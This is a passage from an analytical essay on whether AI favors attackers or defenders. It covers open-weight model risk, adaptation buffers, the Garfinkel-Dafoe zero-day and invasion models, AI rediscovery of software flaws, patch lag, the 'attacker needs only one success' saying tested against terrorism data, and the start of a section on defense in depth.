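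The objection Buterin found most compelling is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, long before the defenses are ready. He responds by proposing legal liability for harm, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so they could not favor one company over another. The scheme would still centralize a lot of power, and by including it Buterin accepts that building defenses first may not be fast enough.

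### Open models and marginal risk

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards much more easily than a closed model's. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging such releases by how large a threat is without the model, what defenses already exist, how much risk the model adds, and how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.

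The test is about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that only repeats what a library would provide rightly passes. Anyone who uses the test to clear a more dangerous model has to assume that existing defenses can handle the added risk.

They warn that small increases in risk can compound even if each looks acceptable. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, twenty releases raise it by 165%, yet each release passes the test because earlier ones have become part of its baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar baseline in 2020, telling researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same work and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Regulators could instead compare every model with those available on a fixed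 date. This would reveal the accumulated risk, but regulators might then blame the latest developer for risk that earlier ones created.

### Adapting before capabilities spread

Any attempt to control access to AI capabilities gets harder as they become cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that governments would have to police ever smaller developers, and that society should also learn to live with the capabilities that spread anyway. They call the second approach adaptation, and compare using both to cutting emissions while also preparing for climate change.

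Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Against criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), warn staff about suspicious messages (defense), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever steals them (remedy). Only the warnings are defense as scholars of war used the term. Adaptation can therefore reduce harm even where attackers nearly always get in, if the harm is reversible. A city can restart its power grid, for example, but can't bring back people who died during the outage. Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

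Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping a dangerous AI capability out of reach works only for a limited time. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because these stay expensive, but a fixed capability soon becomes cheap. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking in the same way, she writes, inspectors would eventually have had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

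Toner therefore treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer." Governments could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Defenders could also use the newest models while attackers have only older ones. Because much of her plan involves no AI, it doesn't require AI itself to favor defense, but it does require a long enough buffer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. That may be enough time to buy masks, but probably not to rebuild every water utility's computer systems. Toner admits that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years.

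The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defenses should be downstream of the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can examine the sender, the links and the number of recipients. This works if attackers have to pass a checkpoint that defenders control. Email has such a checkpoint, but an attacker working in a private laboratory may not reach one until very late.

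The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* emphasizes how difficult the alternative, nonproliferation, is to carry out. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

### Unresolved questions

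Bengio and colleagues treat the overall balance between AI's help to attackers and its help to defenders as uncertain and changing, though they cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biology. They also leave open how to steer the balance toward safety, since work on a defensive tool may speed up the attack it was meant to stop. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise warns that AI may change the balance in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure."

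The balance itself depends on policy, which is part of the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues write that it will be shaped partly by choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI. A government therefore can't simply measure the balance and then decide who gets a model, because its decision will change the balance. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reflects the same view from the AI industry, that an AI agent that finds zero days (flaws the defender doesn't yet know about) benefits society when responsible defenders use it and endangers society when criminals do.

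Some developers have acted on this by restricting certain cybersecurity and biology products to organizations they have vetted. This can be justified even if the technology favors attackers when everyone has it, as long as the vetted defenders get it first and use the time well.

### Where the positions part

The writers who disagree most about surveillance agree on much else. Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology, and Toner supports delays before companies release dangerous capabilities openly. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want only to delay the spread of such capabilities by a year or two.

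They disagree about what happens when the delay ends. If defenders can finish their work by then, Toner's buffer is enough, and permanent controls would impose large burdens for little benefit. If destruction stays easier than defense however long defenders work, the buffer only postpones the problem, and the choice is between Bostrom's policing and living with the risk. The answer may well be different for a software flaw, which a repair can remove for good, than for a virus for which nobody can make a vaccine.

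They also disagree about whom to fear, and better measurements of the balance can't resolve that disagreement. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about an easily made weapon and still refuse to wear the camera because they think a government with that much power is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

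## Which side gains when both sides become more capable?

Toner and Buterin both hope that defenders will get better tools before attackers do. But often neither side will have a lead. Attackers and defenders may both get ten times better at finding software flaws in the same year, for example. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that equal gains often don't cancel out. In their main models, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

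### Measuring success at different levels of effort

They start from a contest success function, the type of formula that Bressler, Trager and Dafoe also used:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, measured in dollars or in something more concrete, such as armored divisions. S is the measure of success, such as the amount of territory taken. E[S] is the average success the attacker can expect, so the function can represent attacks that succeed partly or only some of the time, unlike Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, which assumes an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail.

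Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the offense-defense balance from this function. The "ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the minimum the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success. It is the inverse of the cost ratio, so a higher figure favors offense, and a cost ratio of 1.5 becomes a ratio-for-success of 0.67. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the level of success the attacker can expect at a given ratio of investment, such as when both sides invest equally.

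Both measures can change as spending grows. Lynn-Jones once described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three to one, which implies that if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, $6 million just beats $2 million. This can fail for a border wall, since half a wall is nearly useless when the attacker can walk through the gap, but twice the money closes the gap. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

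### Ten flaws and two searchers

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program contains N flaws, and both sides search for them. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. No new flaws appear during the search, and each side's discoveries are independent of the other's.

The attacker therefore finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger. The defender finds D and misses the remaining share, (N − D)/N. Since the searches are independent, the defender has missed the same share of the attacker's finds as of all the flaws. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero days:

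E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. As both sides search more, the attacker gains usable flaws until the defender has found half of the ten. After that, more searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none, however much it searches.

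The curve has the same shape for an attacker with fewer resources. An attacker that puts in a tenth of the defender's effort gets a tenth as many zero days as one that matches the defender, and it still has the most when the defender has found half of the flaws. So the outcome depends mostly on what share of all the flaws the defender can find, and putting in more effort than the attacker doesn't guarantee that this share is large.

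### The same pattern on a battlefield

Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar curve for ground invasions. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the border, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place, and the attacker needs a large local advantage to break through.

Suppose there are ten sectors, each with room for 10,000 attackers, and each defending soldier stops two attackers. If both armies have 10,000 troops and the defender spreads its troops evenly, each sector has 1,000 defenders. The attacker sends everyone to one sector, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 troops on each side, the attacker fills two sectors and gets 12,000 through. With 50,000 on each side, the attacker can fill five sectors, but none of its troops get through because each sector has 5,000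 defenders, enough to stop all 10,000 attackers there.

The model assumes that the defender holds the border and receives no reinforcements during the battle, which is close to the thin front line that Biddle considered easiest to beat. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern remains when the model includes reinforcements and more realistic losses. A much more complicated model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also produces it.

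To explain why such different conflicts behave alike, they describe each as a contest over an attack surface, meaning all the points at which a target can be attacked. Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Full defensive coverage of a point makes an attack there fail. A flaw that the defender has found, for example, is no longer a zero day.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
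- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered poorly.
- The whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at any one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

The third and fourth conditions give the attacker its early gains, and the first two reverse those gains if investment grows far enough. A conflict that doesn't meet all four conditions could still show the pattern, but there is more reason to doubt that it will.

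### Missiles, where volume helps the attacker

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, using a standard model from the military literature. The attacker launches A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

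E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

In a hypothetical example, a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile. Each interceptor works half the time, so a quarter of the missiles survive, and 80% of those hit the ship, which is 20% of all missiles launched. If the attacker launches ten missiles and the ship fires 20 interceptors, the ship takes two hits on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, it takes 20 hits, so the ship is in much more danger even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same.

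The defender can do better by raising the ratio of interceptors to missiles. With four interceptors per missile, an attack of ten missiles would score only 0.5 hits on average. But if both sides grow at a constant ratio, only the attacker gains, unless the defender can launch so many interceptors that no missile gets past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this would work, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. They think defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

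Speed can have a similar effect to volume. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models computer intruders who must get through a set of defenses before anyone detects them. If intruders and detection both become twice as fast, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make twice as many in the same time.

### How many flaws are there?

The software model is encouraging only if the defender can get past the turning point. In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson gave an example in which the defender has no realistic chance of doing so. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker working for the Irish Republican Army has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The British Army's defender has expert staff, laboratories and help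 from allies, and can test for 10 million hours a year.

After one year the attacker can expect to have found one bug and the defender 10,000. Those 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender hasn't found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's, but his assumptions imply the lower figures, which strengthen his point.) The defender does 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and is still at the very beginning of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Reaching the turning point would take about 50 times more work.

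Anderson considered several ways the attacker's advantage might shrink. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker can make up for it with a hundred volunteers. More usefully, one change may remove a whole class of flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) prevents a common memory error. Developers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. When a system has an enormous number of flaws, reducing that number in these two ways looks like a better use of effort than searching harder.

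Whether new flaws stop turning up also depends on who or what is searching. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modeled the rate of discovery as C × t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C sets the initial rate, and α determines how quickly the rate falls. For simple automated tools that feed a program random variations of its input, α was between 2 and 4 in experiments, and discoveries stop within months. For people hunting flaws for rewards, α was about 0.4. With Lohn and Jackson's estimate of C for this group, the model predicts about a hundred flaws found in the first year and about 26 in the tenth.

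When α is below 1, the formula sets no upper limit on the total number of flaws, so the defender never finds them all. Lohn and Jackson concluded that more creative search tools could keep supplying flaws for attackers to exploit and defenders to manage, though they acknowledged that the real number must be finite. Their figures come from people and simple tools, so they don't show whether current AI, which combines speed with some of that creativity, comes close to finding every flaw.

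Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add ten a month, and defenders find and repair a fifth of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at about 50, because a fifth of 50 is ten. If defenders repair two-fifths each month instead, it settles at about 25, so attackers still have flaws to look for, though fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought defense would gain a decisive advantage in the long run only if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

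The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, shows how hard it is to know where a program is on the curve. AI-assisted searching has brought it close to a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. We can't tell from the count alone whether defenders are draining an old stock of vulnerabilities or the stock is much larger than anyone thought.

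### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model treats the attacker's and defender's searches as unrelated. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows that the outcome depends heavily on this assumption. He imagines a superior defensive AI that identifies and blocks a million flaws and attack techniques, and an inferior offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs only one that the defender missed, and has about a 63% chance of finding one even if the defender has covered 99.9% of the pool. But if the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the defender will already have blocked all thousand of the attacker's options.

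In the ten-flaw model, the attacker expects 2.5 zero days if each side finds five flaws independently, but has none if both find the same five. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore noted that automated tools might help defenders by making everyone's discoveries more alike.

Researchers had already tried to measure this overlap for human searchers. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so a defender's search barely reduces the attacker's supply. Two 2017 estimates of the rate of rediscovery differed. The research organization RAND studied a private group's collection of zero days. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else discovering one of them was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% in a year, although 40% became public over the life of the collection. In a different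 data set, which included flaws in Android and the Chrome browser, 15–20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*.

The two estimates may differ because RAND's data came from one small and possibly unusual collection, and a group that wants to keep its zero days secret may prefer ones that others won't find. If finds are independent, the chance that the defender also has a given flaw equals the share of all flaws the defender has found. Both annual rates are far below the 50% turning point, so on this rough reading, more searching by both sides would have helped attackers at that time.

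AI seems to have raised the overlap considerably, at least for some flaws. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period, when developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it. Lang (2026) was supporting another contributor to a security mailing list, who had advised treating anything a language model finds as already publicly known. In November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that people were publicly discussing a third of the nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues that OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched.

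Controlled tests give a more mixed picture. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could find real flaws that an AI system had already discovered. They could find most of the flaws over several runs, but never in a single run. Four runs of a model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one run. Dividing the runs among different models worked even better, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped.

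*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports a similar split, based on the security company Snyk scanning the same code five times with each model. Of the known flaws that models found, 85% turned up in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' additional reports did, and nearly half appeared just once. Some of these additional reports may be false alarms, so they are weaker evidence about real flaws.

Different models' findings overlap less when the flaws are harder to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Mythos may have had a better setup or a larger budget, so the test doesn't isolate model quality. Stronger models have also since replaced the ones it used.

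These results suggest that, with AI, the easier flaws come closer to Lohn's second case, in which a capable defender finds whatever a weaker attacker would. Which of the harder flaws a search finds still seems closer to random. A defender should probably search many times with several models, because an attacker needs only one lucky run with a model the defender didn't use. The tests start from flaws that someone has already found, so they can't show how many flaws no model finds.

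### When finding a flaw does not fix it

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also implicitly assumes that a flaw is fixed as soon as the defender discovers it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

If defenders repair only a share r of what they find, the number of flaws an attacker can expect to find and use becomes min(N, A) × (N − r × min(N, D)) / N. The table compares full repair with 60% repair, again for ten flaws and equal effort.

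| Effort by each side | All finds repaired | 60% of finds repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

At full effort, the defender knows about all ten flaws, so none is a zero day, but four remain open to attack. The late advantage for defense has almost disappeared. If the defender repairs half or fewer of the flaws it finds, the advantage disappears completely, and more searching by both sides helps the attacker until both have found every flaw.

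How much a defender gains from finding the same flaws as an attacker also depends on repair. Suppose both sides find the same five flaws and the defender repairs three. The attacker can use all five until the repairs arrive, and the remaining two after that. When the two sides' findings overlap, attackers probably know about the flaws that the defender has found but not yet repaired.

Pogorelec (2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*) reports that Linux kernel version 7.4 comes with a new guide to reporting security flaws, including ones that AI finds. Under the new rules, AI-found flaws go through the public process without an embargo. Rudra (2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*) explains that AI tools find the same flaws so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Dropping the embargo makes sense if attackers will find the flaw anyway.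 But if a flaw is so hard to find that only one searcher is likely to find it, publishing it before the fix is ready could still help attackers more than defenders.

Installing a repair often takes longer than writing it. Lohn and Jackson found that 78% of repairs existed before the flaw became public, but for about half of all flaws, it took roughly 100 days for half of the affected systems to get the repair. At that rate, fewer than one system in five has it after a month. They concluded that installing repairs faster could matter more than automating the writing of either repairs or attacks. Discovery has since become much faster. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that only 126 had led to entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.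 Catalog entries aren't repairs, so this doesn't measure how many remain open, but it shows how far discovery can outpace the steps that follow it.

The economist Tom Cunningham draws a related distinction between plugging holes and watching them. If defenders can plug every hole they find, better search on both sides eventually favors them, because the holes run out. If they can only watch holes and have limited attention, better search favors the attacker. Suppose there are ten holes and the defender has enough guards for three. When each side can find only one hole, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 unguarded holes. When both can find all ten, the attacker has seven to choose from.

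Software is usually in the first group, which is why many people hope that AI will eventually favor defense there. But a hospital scanner whose maker no longer issues updates is in the second. Its owner can monitor the machine or disconnect it from the network, and has to keep doing so for every such device. As AI finds more flaws that can't be repaired, the owner has less attention to give each device.

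All of these models also assume that both sides improve together. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations whose defenses lag, and warns that attackers who replace skilled labor with AI could launch far more attacks. In the ten-flaw model, if the attacker's effort rises from 1 to 5 while the defender's stays at 1, the attacker's expected zero days rise from 0.9 to 4.5. A small company is partly protected because the software's maker searches for flaws on its behalf, but the company still has to install the fixes.

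## Does the attacker need only one success?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, the attacker's advantage rises and falls with investment. The defender's dilemma is the more pessimistic claim that the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time.

The saying goes back to the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On October 12, 1984, it bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying for her party's conference, killing five people but leaving Thatcher unhurt. The IRA then told the British, in a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), that "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always."

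By 2002 programmers had their own version. *Writing Secure Code*, a manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, has a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma." Its first principle, as O'Reilly lists the contents, is that the defender must defend every point while the attacker can choose the weakest. Another is that defenders can prepare only for known attacks. IEEE's review of the book objected to this last principle, calling it "an excellent example of why you need a design basis." Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) titled their RAND study of corporate security *The Defender's Dilemma*. SecurityWeek's report on the study repeated the line about being lucky once, but added that the defender's job is to make that luck too expensive.

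Writers on AI also use the saying. *Tipping the Scales* starts from it and warns that AI may increase the attackers' advantage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, argues that an attacking agent needs only one overlooked case, while defenders must secure every path through a program. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* extends the comparison to biology. Researchers also judge attacks and defenses by unequal standards. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Published research may therefore make defenses look weaker than they are.

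### The case for the saying

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold that overall chance to 10%, the defender must cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the defender must cut it to about 0.01%. Lohn applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that if it allows more attempts in the same time, defenders have to stop a larger share of them to keep the rate of intrusions constant.

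The arithmetic is correct, but it describes real attacks only when attempts are numerous, require few resources and are independent of each other, and the defender learns nothing from failed ones. One success must also achieve the attacker's goal and cause damage that nobody can contain afterward.

The IRA's own campaign did not meet these conditions, and it never killed Thatcher. Patrick Magee, who planted the Brighton bomb, had abandoned an earlier attack in England because his handler was a police informer. The Brighton attack took two years to plan. Investigators then found Magee's palm print on a hotel registration card, and in June 1985 police arrested him and four others in Glasgow, disrupting a plan to set off sixteen bombs in tourist destinations that summer.

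Attempts are often not independent, either. If one organization in ten has a weakness that gives an attacker a 10% chance per attempt, and the other nine have none, the average chance per attempt is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen organization succeeds is only about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if attempts were independent, because nine organizations in ten have no weakness to exploit.

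An attacker may also need more than one success. Lohn notes that a few defensive successes can defeat attackers on a short timeline if they delay the attack until a crisis is over. Spies who want to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defender expels them. Because the defender needs only one success to discover a spy, a 10% chance of detection each month leaves the spy only a 28% chance of lasting a year undiscovered.

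Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* accepts that an attacker needs only one success if getting in is the attacker's only goal. Defenders who also try to detect and contain intruders get further chances to stop them before they get away with what they came to steal.

### When failure is costly

A failed attempt can get the attacker arrested or reveal a technique that defenders then block. Suppose each failure has a probability q of ending the campaign. On each attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability p, fails and has to stop with probability (1 − p)q, and otherwise tries again from the same position. The campaign must eventually end in one of the first two ways, so the chance of ever succeeding is

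p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 1% and q at 10%, this comes to about 9%, even for an attacker willing to continue forever. The average campaign lasts only nine attempts.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (q) | Chance of ever succeeding if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

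When both probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio. Police who double the chance of catching a failed attacker therefore help about as much as engineers who halve the chance that an attack works. The formula leaves out what attackers learn from their failures, which could raise p over time.

The value of q varies widely. Lohn thinks a single failure does little harm to a computer intruder unless it exposes techniques or infrastructure. States may hold back for fear of retaliation, and even criminals sheltered by their governments probably know that this protection has limits. But this restraint has not prevented attacks on hospitals, a major fuel pipeline and the electric grid.

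### What happens to terrorist plots

Terrorism offers good evidence because researchers have recorded many failed plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), published by START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson counted a plot as successful if the plotters carried out the violent act they had planned, however many people it killed. Only 15 plots succeeded completely, and another ten succeeded in part. The authorities, relatives or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots.

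Most of the foiled plots ended early. The researchers could establish the stage at which 114 plots were discovered, and for 61 of these it was while the plotters were still telling others what they intended. Only 12 of the 61 reached the final stage, and most of those were stings in which undercover officers had supplied weapons that didn't work.

Some of the people caught in the stings might never have attacked anyone without help from an informant, which would make the defense look better than it was. On the other hand, the data come from public sources, which may omit plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret.

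People who plotted alone succeeded much more often. True lone wolves accounted for only 14% of plots, but 63% of the definite or possible lone wolves had some success. Surveillance and informants stopped most of the other foiled plots, and both work less well against someone who confides in nobody.

European figures show a similar difference, with simple attacks on unguarded targets usually succeeding. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and three failed. Jihadists completed nine of their 24 attacks, and lone actors carried out all nine. Left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 11 of 12, but they mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

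Europol's overall completion rate of 49% is not comparable with START's 12%, because START includes plots that ended when someone was still only talking about an attack, whereas Europol relies on what each country reports as an attack under its own laws. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released* reports that Britain has disrupted 19 late-stage plots since the start of 2020, but a count of foiled plots can't give a success rate without the number that got through.

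The American data count heavily against the saying for an individual plotter. If nine out of ten failures end in prison, a plotter with a 12% chance of complete success on each attempt has only a 13% chance of ever succeeding. But the United States as a whole faced 121 plots, and at 12% each, six are enough to make at least one complete success more likely than not.

### One target or any target

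The saying is therefore much stronger when "the attacker" means everyone who might attack. The attacker in the earlier example had a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If eight such attackers work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54%. Arresting one of them doesn't stop the others, unless it frightens them or leads the police to them.

The choice of target makes a similar difference. Lohn points out that criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can pick whichever hospital or school has the worst defenses. In the example where one organization in ten is weak, 100 attempts on a single organization had about a 10% chance of success. One attempt on each of 100 different organizations has a 63% chance, because the attacker no longer spends every attempt on a target that may be impossible to break into.

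Attackers still have to consider each target worth the cost of an attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that if AI substantially lowers this cost, sophisticated attackers will start attacking smaller organizations that they used to ignore. Lohn suggests that AI could also offset this by giving these organizations capable defenders, which would leave fewer easy targets.

An organization and society can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same numbers. If 10,000 organizations each have a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, each can expect one about every thousand years, while society should expect about ten every year.

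### How AI changes the numbers

AI most clearly raises n, the number of attempts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents make attacks economically viable because an attacker can run many of them in parallel. Speeding up defenders equally may not offset this. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), vulnerabilities appear and wait until someone patches or exploits them. Without AI, attackers exploit 2.06 vulnerabilities per unit of time. When AI makes both sides four times faster, they exploit 8.24, and when only attackers have AI, they exploit 13.23. But the model assumes that vulnerabilities also appear four times as fast, so the increase depends on AI adding flaws to software at that pace.

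AI can raise or lower p, the chance that an attempt works, depending on which side it helps more. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play 23 matches in which two teams each defended a computer while attacking the other's. Of the 46 teams, 25 patched at least one vulnerability and 13 broke into their opponent's machine. Only seven patched a vulnerability, kept the service running throughout and let nobody in, which was the strictest standard for defense.

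Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, so the 15% figure does not by itself confirm the defender's dilemma. Of the 18 teams that patched something but still missed the standard, 14 had failed to keep the service running, and the other four missed it solely because of an intruder. The matches lasted 15 minutes and used Claude Sonnet 4. The success rates are out of date because that 2025 model is much weaker than current ones, but they still show how much a defender's score can depend on the definition of success.

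AI could raise or lower q, the chance that a failure ends the campaign. Lohn expects that attackers who use similar AI may be harder to tell apart, and that AI may make it easier to frame someone else. But more attacks leave more traces, which AI can help investigators piece together.

Making attempts faster helps an attacker because investigations take time. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each day of shutting an attacker down, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who makes one attempt a day has roughly a 9% chance of ever succeeding. At 100 attempts a day, the chance that any one failure ends the campaign falls to about 0.1%, and the attacker's chance of success rises to about 91%. Defenders can prevent this only if they get much faster at detecting attackers and shutting them down. AI helps a terrorist less if the attack has to be carried out in person, because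 each failure can still lead to prison.

### Where the saying holds

The saying that an attacker needs only one success is weakest for attacks on a particular, well-defended target when failure exposes the attacker. This covers most elaborate terrorist plots, and also spying that must stay hidden for months.

The attacker needs only one success in fraud and ransomware, where many criminals will accept any victim and rarely face consequences when an attempt fails. Some attacks will always succeed, but the harm depends on how many do. If criminals make 10,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, about 100 succeed. Halving that chance prevents about 50 of those crimes, even though at least one success remains practically certain.

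The saying matters most when one success causes harm that nobody can contain or reverse. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. Among deliberate attacks, an engineered disease that spreads from person to person could come closest to this. But attempts at biological terrorism have been rare. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If each attempt at a catastrophe had a 1% chance of working, 20 attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success, and 200 would have an 87% chance. AI could therefore make such a catastrophe likely just by enabling more people to try, even if each still had only a 1% chance.

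## Does defense in depth turn the advantage to the defender?

The defender's dilemma treats an attack as a single event that either succeeds or fails. But someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to find something worth stealing and get it out, and defenders can put an obstacle or an alarm at each step. Security engineers call this defense in depth, meaning that an attack must get past several layers of protection. Its advocates reverse the dilemma, arguing that the attacker has to succeed at every stage, while the defender may need to catch the attack only once.

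### The kill chain

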